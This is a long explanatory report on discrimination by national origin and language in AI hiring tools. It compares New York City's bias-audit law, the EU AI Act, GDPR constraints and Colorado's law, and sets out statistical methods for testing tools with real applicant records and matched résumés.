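Two directives adopted in 2024 should now give these public bodies much broader powers. Member states had to put the directives into national law by June 19, 2026, according to the disability organisation ENIL. An equality body must be able to investigate, offer mediation and issue opinions or binding decisions. It must also be able to go to court in at least one of three ways: on behalf of victims, in support of them or in its own name.

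A case brought in an equality body's own name could be the best way to challenge a hiring tool, because most people harmed by a score never learn of it. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, bodies designated under the act will also be able to see the documentation it requires. If the documentation isn't enough, they can ask the authorities that supervise AI products to organise a technical test. By July 2026, 21 member states had designated some or all of their equality bodies for this role.

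Almost none of the bodies the European Commission consulted felt able to assess an AI system for discrimination; Finland's was the notable exception. Governments also reported almost no experience of testing algorithms. Only the Netherlands mentioned cases of algorithmic discrimination before a court or equality body, and one concerned the tax authority's handling of benefits. Only Austria has rules that make such discrimination easier for victims to prove. These findings come from governments' own replies about recent years and omit the Bologna ruling and the 2018 Finnish credit case. Still, they suggest that a judge in Berlin would find very few precedents.

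Winning may not bring much money. Sanctions are "usually too low", according to the European Commission's *EU legislation combating racial or ethnic discrimination*, a summary of the July report. A study for the Commission found that awards are often symbolic while litigation is expensive. For a tester's job paying €4,500 a month, the German cap of three months' pay comes to €13,500, and courts can award less. The study also found that countries lack sanctions for discrimination against large groups of people who can't be identified, and most people rejected by a biased screen would be in that position.

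Twenty-one governments called their sanctions effective or relatively effective, but 12 of 17 civil society groups thought they were not. Only the governments of Latvia, Portugal and Spain saw a need to adapt sanctions to algorithmic decisions.

### The employer's liability and the vendor's

An employer is liable for discrimination in its hiring even if it took care, because the Court of Justice held in *Dekker* that this liability can't depend on fault. German courts have held an employer responsible for a discriminatory advert that the public employment agency published for it. Blaming a software company would not relieve an employer of liability either.

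Applicants have a much weaker claim against the vendor. The Racial Equality Directive applies to "all persons" in the public and private sectors, which is broad enough to include a firm that screens applicants, but it leaves remedies largely to national law. In 2014 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that only the employer, not the recruitment agency it had used, owes compensation under the AGG. A vendor usually has even less contact with applicants than an agency does, so a claim like Mobley's against Workday would probably fail in Germany.

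The vendor is more exposed if it follows a discriminatory request. The directive treats an instruction to discriminate as discrimination, and in 20 member states both the person who gives the instruction and the person who receives it can be liable, according to the European Commission. Twenty-two member states prohibit implicit instructions, such as stating a preference. If the company asked for "people who fit in here, ideally German" and the vendor's engineer wrote that into the prompt, a claimant in many countries could pursue both firms. However, from 2002 to 2025, experts found only 23 cases on instructions to discriminate.

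*SCHUFA* makes vendors more accountable under the GDPR, but perhaps only slightly. The credit agency in that case held its own data on people and sold scores to many lenders. A hiring vendor usually processes applicants' data on the employer's instructions, so the employer answers most of their requests. If the vendor also uses the résumés to train its own products, it becomes responsible for that use. It could then owe compensation for breaching data protection law, though such a breach is not the same as discrimination.

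The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make claims against vendors easier. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a firm's fault had caused the harm. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of what the proposal would cover. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, after member states and Parliament failed to agree on it.

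The new Product Liability Directive does not fill the gap. It covers software, including AI, that firms place on the market after December 9, 2026, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it compensates only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Under its preamble, discrimination and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so an applicant who became clinically depressed after a rejection might try to claim under the directive, but she would have to connect her illness to a defect in the software. An employer that has paid compensation can't use the directive to recover a purely financial loss either, and would have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

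## What existing audit rules check, and what they leave out

An applicant who sees her own score still can't tell whether the tool treats other Hindi or Turkish speakers the same way. Finding out means comparing many applicants, which an audit rule can require the employer or vendor to do. New York City has had such a rule since July 2023. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require vendors to check hiring tools for bias. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required impact assessments, but replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. None of the three requires anyone to count applicants by nationality, national origin or language.

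### New York City's calculation

Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool within the past year. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool whose score or ranking is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached by other means. The invented company's recruiter interviews everyone above the cut-off, and the score alone eliminates the rest, so the law applies. If the recruiter read every résumé and gave the score no more weight than her own opinion, the company could argue that it needed no audit.

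The auditor sorts applicants by sex and by the seven race and ethnicity categories of the EEO-1, the workforce report that larger US employers file with the EEOC. The auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each category, then does the same for the fourteen combinations of sex and race or ethnicity.

For a tool that gives marks, the rule instead uses a "scoring rate", the share of a category whose marks are above the median for all applicants. This measure can miss the applicants who lose an interview. Suppose the median mark in New York is 68 and the cut-off for an interview is 78. If "Hindi (native)" lowers an applicant's mark from 81 to 74, she loses the interview, but both marks are above the median, so she counts as a success either way. An auditor who treated the cut-off as part of the tool would use selection rates and count her as rejected.

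The rule sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of its worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". A quarter of the Asian women (three of 12) score above the median, compared with three-quarters of the Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published that figure could keep using the tool under Local Law 144, but publishing it would also give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue under the discrimination statutes.

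The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the people in the data, which would be fewer than 16 of the 800 New York applicants. The summary must still give the reason for the omission, the number of people in the category and their selection or scoring rate. The rule's other example shows why regulators allowed this. In it, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more success would have made it 0.90. But the same groups can go without a ratio every year. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published under the law by November 2024 and often found no ratio for Pacific Islander or Native American applicants.

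### How the categories merge nationalities

The EEO-1 category "Asian" covers the Far East, Southeast Asia and the Indian subcontinent. In New York, 250 applicants had Indian origins, and 58 of them (23.2%) advanced. Suppose another 130 applicants had Chinese origins and the model scored their résumés higher, so 52 of them (40%) advanced. The audit would then report that 110 of 380 Asian applicants (28.9%) advanced, compared with 26.2% of the other 420 applicants. Asian applicants would appear to do slightly better than everyone else, even though Indian applicants advanced at little more than half the rate of Chinese applicants.

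"White" is at least as broad, because it covers people with origins in Europe, the Middle East or North Africa. An Egyptian, a Turk, a Pole and an American with Irish ancestors would all be in this category. If the Berlin applicants had applied in New York, and all of them were White by this definition, the audit would show one rate of 27%. It would not separately show the 18% rate for people whose applications went through machine translation.

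In March 2024 the federal government added a Middle Eastern or North African category to its statistical standards. The examples given for the category include Egyptians and Iranians but not Turks. New York City's audit rule follows the EEO-1 form, so audits there will use the new category only if the form adopts it. The rule defines its categories by what employers must report, so the city might have to rewrite it if the EEOC goes ahead with its plan to stop collecting EEO-1 reports.

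The rule sets only a minimum, so auditors may count more groups. But Gerchick and colleagues report that nearly every audit they reviewed covered only the required categories.

### What the published audits contain

An audit normally has to use historical data, meaning records of real applicants, but these can come from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but the result is hard to apply to any one employer because each can set its own cut-off and attract different applicants. The audit could miss a gap in the New York company's hiring if its records were combined with those of a dozen other firms that receive few Indian résumés.

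Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit included. Several companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted audits of HireVue interview tools that seemed to contain results from the same analysis. About 16% of the audit reports used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real applicants. One of these used applicant scores from a random number generator, so it didn't test the hiring tool.

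Missing information is a bigger problem because it affects most audits. Applicants can decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked those details for some of the people the tool had assessed. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

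In the city's own example, 52 of 119 Pacific Islander applicants advance, for an impact ratio of 0.85, and the tool has also assessed 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Pacific Islanders, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 14% to 82%, depending on how many of them advanced, and the impact ratio could be from 0.27 to 1.58.

If all the applicants of unknown race came from one group, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8, though the researchers acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic. If the unknown applicants had the same racial mix as the known ones, the share would still be 28%. The problem is worse for national origin because employers seldom ask about it, so it is unknown for almost every applicant.

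Even so, 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. An earlier, smaller collection of 13 audit reports found 96% of individual ratios above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because one audit can contain more than twenty ratios, and a single low ratio is enough to place it in the 53%.

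The auditor must not have worked on the tool or have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer. But the employer or vendor chooses the auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to report favorably so that it is hired again. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm gave a failing result.

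### Compliance and enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators spent up to half an hour on each employer's website looking for an audit or a notice to applicants. Of 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The 253 without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool counts for enough in the decision to need one. Someone looking at the website can't tell whether the employer decided honestly. The study's title refers to this uncertainty.

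The city has done little to find out. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

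The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but when the Comptroller's staff later reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations.

Timko and Schmidt describe the department's reply to the state audit in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells the bias audits the law requires and gains from stricter enforcement.) The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it refused to set up a way to look for violations that nobody had complained about. This leaves a serious gap, because applicants who never learn about the tool won't complain.

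Enforcement may get tougher. Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, has run the department since early 2026 with more staff, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. But even perfect enforcement would produce more tables by race and sex, which would still group the Indian applicants under "Asian".

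### What the AI Act asks of vendors

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Article 10 requires the vendor of such a system to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The vendor must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

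The article names no groups but covers whatever discrimination EU law prohibits, so a vendor has good reason to look at ethnic origin and at the nationality of EU citizens. But it doesn't require vendors to calculate a particular ratio, and a vendor that compared only men and women could say it had examined its data for bias. A regulator would then have to show why that wasn't enough.

The most useful requirement for the Berlin applicants is that the data must take account of the features of the geographical and contextual setting where people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. A vendor that tests on American résumés and then sells the tool in Germany would have trouble meeting this requirement. A German grade of 1.3, a Polish degree title and a line about Turkish military service are all ordinary in Berlin applications, so the test data should include them.

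The languages a vendor should test depend on the purpose it declares. If the instructions say the tool handles résumés in any language, the vendor should have tested Polish and Turkish, but if they cover only English and German, it can probably test just those two. The invented company invites applications in every language, so it would be using a tool limited to English and German outside its instructions, which Article 26 forbids. An employer should therefore look for a list of tested languages before it writes "apply in any language" in an advert.

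A vendor that builds on someone else's language model may have written only a prompt and trained nothing itself. For systems developed without training, the act applies Article 10 only to the test data, and the vendor could argue that its product is such a system. Test data still matters most here, because a vendor can discover the seven-point deduction without knowing what text the model learned from.

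### Self-assessment, impact assessments and standards

No outsider has to check any of this for a hiring tool. The vendor assesses its own system, signs a declaration of compliance and puts the CE mark on it. Its technical file must describe how it tested for potentially discriminatory effects and include signed test reports. Supervisory authorities can demand the file, but applicants can't. The instructions for use must state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. These instructions also go into a public EU database, so some performance figures may become public.

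The EU AI Act requires the vendor to monitor the product while it is on the market and to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but it does not require an annual audit as New York does. A bad result has more serious consequences than in New York, at least on paper. The vendor must correct a system that breaches the act and report serious incidents, including breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, to the authorities. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

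Employers have less to do. Article 27 requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before an organisation first uses a high-risk system, but it applies mainly to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that score people for credit or certain insurance. Barcelona's public employment agency would therefore have to carry out an assessment, but a private software company hiring testers would not.

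The GDPR partly fills this gap. It requires an impact assessment when automated processing evaluates people systematically and leads to decisions that significantly affect them, which describes the Berlin tool well. The assessment should consider the risk of discrimination, but it needn't include selection rates for any group, and the employer needn't publish it.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that became law in July 2026, also delayed these duties for hiring tools from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market by the new date comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The Berlin tool is already in use, so its vendor might sell the same version in 2028 without any of these checks. But hiring software changes often, and replacing its language model could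 well count as a substantial modification. The amendments also expanded permission to use sensitive data to find bias, but added no duty to look for it.

Technical standards are meant to turn Article 10 into requirements engineers can follow. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on one for dataset quality (prEN 18284) and another for managing bias (prEN 18283). Both were still drafts in late 2025, when the two bodies aimed to finish the main AI Act standards around the end of 2026. According to Orrick, delays to the standards contributed to the postponement. A vendor that follows a finished standard is legally presumed to comply only once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so following a draft doesn't give a vendor that protection.

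### Colorado and other duties

Colorado's 2024 act would have been the first broad state law on AI discrimination. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement that drops the act's impact assessments, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the new law, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, and requires no bias audit.

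It gives each applicant information. An employer must give notice that it uses automated technology in the decision. If the employer rejects someone, it has 30 days to describe in plain language what the technology did. The applicant can then correct wrong facts about herself and ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". She can't demand a correction of the score. For example, she could have a misread German grade fixed, but if the model read the grade correctly and scored her lower because of her university, there would be no factual error to correct.

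Colorado's law requires vendors to tell employers about a tool's known limitations. A vendor that knows its product handles Polish poorly would have to disclose that, but the law doesn't require vendors to find out. The law does mention language in requiring employers and vendors to make their notices reasonably accessible to people with limited English.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time position.

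Colorado published interim draft rules on October 6, 2026, with a cover letter saying that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asks for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. A lawsuit by x.AI might also have delayed the start, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), but on November 20 *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the date as January 1.

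California's privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They apply to larger businesses, and only to decisions that software makes without real human involvement, which would include the invented company's rejections below the cut-off. Applicants must be able to opt out or appeal to a person. There is an exception for a tool that only assesses ability to do the job, if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wants the exception has a reason to test its tool, and unlawful discrimination includes discrimination by national origin as well as by race and sex. The rules don't prescribe a calculation, so a weak test may be enough until somebody challenges it.

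Other laws impose narrower duties. If an employer relies solely on AI analysis of video interviews to choose whom to meet in person, Illinois has since 2022 required it to report the race and ethnicity of applicants who do and don't advance. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, requires companies such as food-delivery apps to evaluate their automated systems at least every two years, including the effects on equal treatment. Neither law requires a count by nationality or language. The state discrimination laws that cover AI create a strong incentive to test, but apart from the duties above, New York City's law is the only one discussed here that requires a private employer to obtain a statistical audit of its hiring tool.

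### The rules side by side

| Question | New York City | EU AI Act | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force for hiring tools | July 2023 | December 2, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Groups counted | Sex, seven race and ethnicity categories, and combinations | None named; the vendor chooses | None |
| Languages tested | Not mentioned | Depends on the tool's purpose and setting | None |
| Whose data | Real applicants, often pooled; sometimes test data | The vendor's training and test data | No testing |
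| Who checks | Independent auditor | The vendor | Nobody |
| How often | Every year | Before sale, after substantial changes, and monitoring in between | Not applicable |
| What becomes public | Rates and impact ratios | Instructions for use, perhaps with some results by group | A notice that the employer uses the technology |
| After a bad result | Nothing under this law | Correction, possible report to authorities, possible fine | No result to act on |

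The next table applies each law to the differences in the invented case, assuming that every law covers all the applicants in both cities. The table also includes an AI interview and a form that rejects people based on their citizenship.

| Difference | New York City | EU AI Act | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks off for "Hindi (native)" or an Indian degree | Only if the rate for all Asian applicants drops | If the vendor thinks to test it | No |
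| Qualifications lost in translation from Polish or Turkish | No | Probably, if the vendor says the tool accepts those languages | Perhaps for one applicant who asks |
| Marks off for a Turkish name, language and degree together | No | If the vendor tests the signals in combination | No |
| Low interview scores because of accent | Only where accent follows a racial category | If the vendor tests with varied speakers | No |
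| Form that rejects by citizenship | No | Probably not | Probably, in the explanation to each rejected applicant |

Checks under the AI Act are the most likely to find the first four differences, but each entry depends on a decision by the vendor, which would rather not find anything. New York's law leaves much less to discretion but would miss most of them. In the earlier count by origin, Indian applicants had an impact ratio of 0.79. An audit would show that ratio if they were the only Asian applicants and everyone else belonged to one category. Even then, a reader would not know that Hindi was the reason.

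The form in the last row rejects everyone who gives the wrong answer. It follows a rule that a person wrote, so it falls outside New York's definition of an automated tool, which requires a computer to determine at least some of the factors that matter. The AI Act similarly excludes rules written entirely by people. But Colorado's definition covers almost any computation that sorts people, so its law, which requires no testing, is the most likely to reveal this most direct form of citizenship screening, through the cases of individual rejected applicants.

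The rules also leave out translation. New York's rule doesn't count the output of translation or transcription software as a score. Colorado exempts tools used only to translate or organise information for human review. The AI Act's preamble lists document translation among the preparatory tasks that may not be high-risk. These exemptions make sense when a person reads the translation. In Berlin, the translation goes straight into a scoring model. The score remains subject to all three laws, but nobody has to check the translation.

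### The case for narrow audits

Counting only a few broad groups has practical advantages. If every auditor uses the same categories, regulators can compare tools, and employers can use records they already keep for the EEOC. An audit with a fixed list of calculations is also cheaper than an open-ended investigation, which matters to a firm that hires 20 people a year.

New York's audits are hard to compare. More than half had at least one impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if every group is measured against the most successful one. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits, so a reader might be comparing a tool for hiring warehouse staff with one for hiring accountants.

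A stronger argument against testing by nationality is that many groups would be small. If 800 applicants come from 20 nationalities, the average group has 40 people, and some may be far smaller. Even if the tool treated everyone alike, testing each group separately at the usual 5% significance level would give about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The employer might then change a sound tool or learn to ignore the alarms. Pooling data from several employers would help, but it would obscure what happens at each one.

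Privacy is another argument against finer categories. An applicant may reasonably wonder why an employer wants to know where her grandparents were born, and if she is rejected, the question may look like evidence of bias. Many applicants already decline to state their race. If employers also asked for ancestry and first language, more applicants would probably leave answers blank, and those applicants would not be a random sample.

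These objections to counting real applicants by origin are much weaker against a test that uses invented résumés, because such a test needs no personal data from applicants and can be as large as the budget allows. New York's rule allows test data only where there are too few real records, and even then requires the same race and sex categories. A company could pay for a separate test of whether "Hindi (native)" lowers an applicant's score, but no rule in force today requires it to.

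## How to test a hiring tool across languages and countries of origin

A company that wants to know whether its tool marks down people who list Hindi has to design the test itself. It needs records of real applicants to see who is not getting interviews, and matched résumés to see whether an origin or language signal is the cause.

### Choosing the comparisons

The legal grounds determine which groups to compare. A test that treats all "foreign" candidates as one group would mix naturalised citizens with visa holders, who have different rights.

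| Ground | Comparison in real records | Change in matched résumés |
|---|---|---|
| National origin or ancestry (US) | Applicants of Indian origin against others; applicants with Hindi or an Indian degree against others | Hindi, Indian degree, Indian name |
| Citizenship status (US) | Applicants by their answer to the work-permit question | The answer on the form |
| Ethnic origin (EU) | Turkish and Polish applicants against others, together and separately | Name, language and degree, one at a time and all together |
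| Nationality of EU citizens (EU) | Polish citizens against German citizens | Stated citizenship, Polish degree, Polish document |

Testing the second row hardly requires statistics, because the company can read the filter settings and submit one test application for each possible answer. Testing for ethnic origin takes more work. After *Slagelse*, several factors together can amount to ethnic origin even when no single one does, so the test has to combine the signals.

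To limit false alarms from testing many groups, the company should write down its comparisons before it looks at any results. With ten planned comparisons, a simple correction is to divide the usual 5% significance level by ten, which raises the threshold from about 2 standard deviations to about 2.8. A better approach is to name two or three main comparisons and treat any other gap as a reason to collect new data.

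### Obtaining data on origin

The easiest data to collect are already in the applications. The tool has to detect a document's language before translating it, and most résumés show where the applicant studied and which languages they speak. A company can count these signals without asking applicants anything new, and they are the same signals the tool processes. But they are an imperfect guide to origin, since some New York applicants have Indian parents and list neither Hindi nor an Indian degree. A company that expects a legal claim will therefore also want to ask applicants about their origin.

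In the US, an employer can ask applicants about their language and country of origin in a voluntary survey, separate from the application, and keep the answers away from recruiters and the hiring tool. Asking is harder in the EU.

Under Article 9 of the GDPR, an employer may not process "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Consent is one exception, but people must give it freely. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) explains that a hiring company generally can't rely on consent, because applicants may fear that refusing will count against them.

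Nationality is not on the GDPR's list of special categories of data, and people of any ethnicity can hold the same passport. The EU Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in *Jyske Finans*, holding that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin. A Berlin employer can therefore compare Polish and German citizens under the GDPR's ordinary rules. It still needs a lawful basis, such as a legitimate interest in preventing discrimination, and must tell applicants the purpose and collect no more data than it needs.

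However, the Court of Justice held in *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian case, that data can be sensitive if they reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, as the name of someone's partner may reveal their sexual orientation. A spreadsheet with columns for nationality, birthplace and native language could similarly reveal ethnic origin. The combination of factors that helps a claimant after *Slagelse* might therefore turn an employer's ordinary records into special-category data.

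### What the Digital Omnibus allows

Employers have had another legal route since July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) added Article 4a to the AI Act. The article lets vendors and employers process special-category data to detect and correct bias, which previously only vendors of high-risk systems could do. The Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary", but lawmakers restored the "strict necessity" test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU's data protection bodies had recommended the stricter test, National Law Review reports.

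An employer may use the data only if it can't detect and correct bias effectively with other data, including synthetic data, and it must record why it had no alternative. It must pseudonymise the data, control and document access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. No other party may receive or access the data.

These conditions are a good reason to run the matched-résumé test first. If invented résumés are enough, the employer doesn't need data on anyone's ethnic origin, and Article 4a doesn't allow it to process that data. If the employer also needs to know how many real applicants lost an interview, it can explain in its records why invented résumés weren't enough. The ban on access by other parties complicates using an outside auditor to count them. A firm that acts only on the employer's instructions might not count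 as another party, but Article 4a is unclear on this.

It is also unclear how far the permission covers a tool already in use. He and colleagues, who wrote before lawmakers agreed the text, expected the new exception to cover only training, validation and test data. The final wording ties vendors of high-risk systems to the AI Act's rules on those datasets, but the paragraph on employers does not tie them to those rules. An employer therefore has a good argument that it may check live results, although the preamble says the earlier limitations still apply. Applicants can decline to answer either way.

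### Counting answers that nobody can see

FINDHR, an EU-funded research project on discrimination in hiring software, designed a way around the consent problem before Article 4a existed. In *Just Hiring! How to counter discrimination in AI-assisted recruiting*, its toolkit for policymakers, the project complained that monitoring with sensitive data "lacks a solid legal ground". He and colleagues developed the project's solution with the Spanish jobs platform InfoJobs. A trusted third party, such as a research centre or a non-profit organisation, invites applicants to provide this data after they know the outcome. Answering is voluntary, and the employer never learns who answered.

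The calculation uses multi-party computation. Suppose the code 3 stands for Turkish origin. The third party draws a random number, say 5,812, adds it to the code and sends the employer the sum, 5,815. The third party keeps −5,812 and deletes the original answer. Neither organisation can work out the answer from its own number. Software that they run jointly can combine the numbers, count how many people with code 3 advanced, and release only the totals. Applicants who decline to answer get a dummy code, so the employer can't tell their records from the others. The answers stay private only if the two organisations don't secretly compare their numbers.

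InfoJobs ran the calculation on 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 people in about 46 minutes. A data scientist built the system in around five months, with help from colleagues. But the trial used only age and gender, which are not special categories, and InfoJobs itself acted as the third party. The trial is good evidence that the calculation works at scale, but it is still unknown whether applicants would tell an outside organisation their ethnic origin.

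The result depends a good deal on who answers the survey. Suppose 36 of 200 applicants of Turkish origin advance (18%) and 240 of 800 others do (30%), so the ratio is 0.60. If 80% of successful applicants answer but only 30% of rejected ones do, the rates among respondents will be 37% and 53%, and the ratio will be 0.69. The joint calculation can correct for this by giving more weight to rejected applicants' answers, since the employer knows how many people it rejected. The correction fails if rejected applicants of Turkish origin are more reluctant to answer than other rejected applicants.

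### Guessing origin from names

An employer that has only names can use software to guess people's origins. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared methods on voters in Florida and North Carolina who had stated their race. The standard American method, which combines surnames with neighbourhoods, was right 68.2% of the time. Language models were right up to 84.7% of the time, or 86.7% when they also had details such as party registration. The standard method also tended to misclassify members of minorities in wealthier neighbourhoods as White, a serious drawback when testing hiring tools for well-paid jobs.

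The accuracy of guessing someone's background from their name varies by group. In *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a labelling method that combined several tools was over 90% accurate for White, Indian and East Asian names, but often mislabelled Middle Eastern, North African or Black names as White. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) cites a survey by Lockhart and colleagues (2023) in which errors about race were most common for Black and Filipino scholars. Guessing from names might therefore work fairly well for Indian applicants in New York and much worse for Egyptian applicants in Berlin.

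Other software guesses a country from a person's name. The classifier in *NameBERT* (2026) was trained on 1.34 million pairs of names and countries, covering 99 countries. Even a very good classifier can't determine citizenship from a name, because a German citizen born in Izmir may have the same surname as her cousins in Turkey.

Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. If the classifier recognises 70% of the same 200 applicants of Turkish origin and mislabels 5% of the 800 others as Turkish, the "Turkish" group contains 140 people of Turkish origin and 40 others. About 21% of this group advance, compared with 29% of everyone else, so the ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Wrong labels can also make the gap look larger if the hiring tool reacts to names, because it then does the most harm to people with recognisably Turkish names, who are also the people the classifier is most likely to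 find.

In the EU, guessing someone's ethnic origin also creates special-category data, so it needs a legal basis just as asking does. Guessing from a face or voice is riskier because the AI Act bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer race, with an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text). Recruiting volunteers who state their own background is a safer way to test an interview tool for accent bias.

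### Measuring real outcomes

Suppose a larger New York employer uses the same tool and has these results for a year:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Rate | Ratio to White applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 1,000 | 260 | 26% | 0.87 |
| Asian, no Indian degree or Hindi | 600 | 192 | 32% | 1.07 |
| Asian, with Indian degree or Hindi | 400 | 68 | 17% | 0.57 |

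The ratio of 0.87 for all Asian applicants looks acceptable under the four-fifths rule. An audit that used only Local Law 144's categories would not divide this group, so it would miss that applicants with the Indian signals advance at little more than half the White rate, while other Asian applicants advance at a slightly higher rate than White applicants.

To check whether chance could explain the gap, the company can calculate how many standard deviations it spans:

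z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the rate for both groups combined. For White applicants and those with the Indian signals, p is 368 ÷ 1,400, or 0.263. The denominator is 0.026, so z is 0.13 ÷ 0.026, or about 5.0. If both groups were equally likely to advance, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. The comparison within the Asian group, 32% against 17%, gives a z of 5.3.

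An employer with a tenth as many applicants might see 30 of 100 White applicants advance and 7 of 40 with the Indian signals. The ratio is 0.58, almost the same as before, but z is about 1.5, short of the usual threshold of about 2. This employer shouldn't report that it found no bias, because if the true rates were 30% and 17%, a comparison of this size would reach significance only about a third of the time.

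A company can work out in advance how many applicants it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level, the number in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| True rates | Impact ratio | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 17% | 0.57 | 163 |
| 30% and 24% | 0.80 | 855 |
| 30% and 27% | 0.90 | 3,547 |

Few employers have 855 applicants from one country, so most could easily miss a gap right at the four-fifths threshold.

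He and colleagues recommend setting minimum numbers of applicants and reporting a margin of error with each rate. For 7 successes out of 40, the simplest formula gives a 95% range of 6% to 29%. The Wilson formula, which usually works better for small groups, gives 9% to 32%. The choice of formula matters here because only the Wilson range includes the White rate of 30%.

A small employer can combine several years of records, or ask the vendor to combine those of several customers, but pooling can hide gaps between groups of applicants. Suppose three small teams with 50 applicants each have a 10-point gap between Indian and other applicants, and a large team with 850 applicants has none. The average gap is 1.5 points when weighted by the number of applicants, but 7.5 points when each team counts equally. He et al. advise reporting both averages.

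The company should also compare people who applied for the same vacancy and have similar experience. It should take the years of experience from the original résumés, not from the fields the tool extracted. If the parser omits two years of experience from every Indian résumé, a comparison based on its output will show those applicants as less experienced than they are, and the gap in results will seem justified.

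### Running the matched-résumé test

The test starts with base résumés that the tool could plausibly accept or reject. Tan and colleagues gave each of theirs a small weakness, such as a missing secondary skill, because a signal of origin or language can't raise a perfect score. The tester then adds these signals. For New York, an Indian name, "Hindi (native)" and a Bangalore degree can each be present or absent, which makes eight versions of every résumé. With 200 base résumés, that is 1,600 applications, which take less than half an hour to process at one per second.

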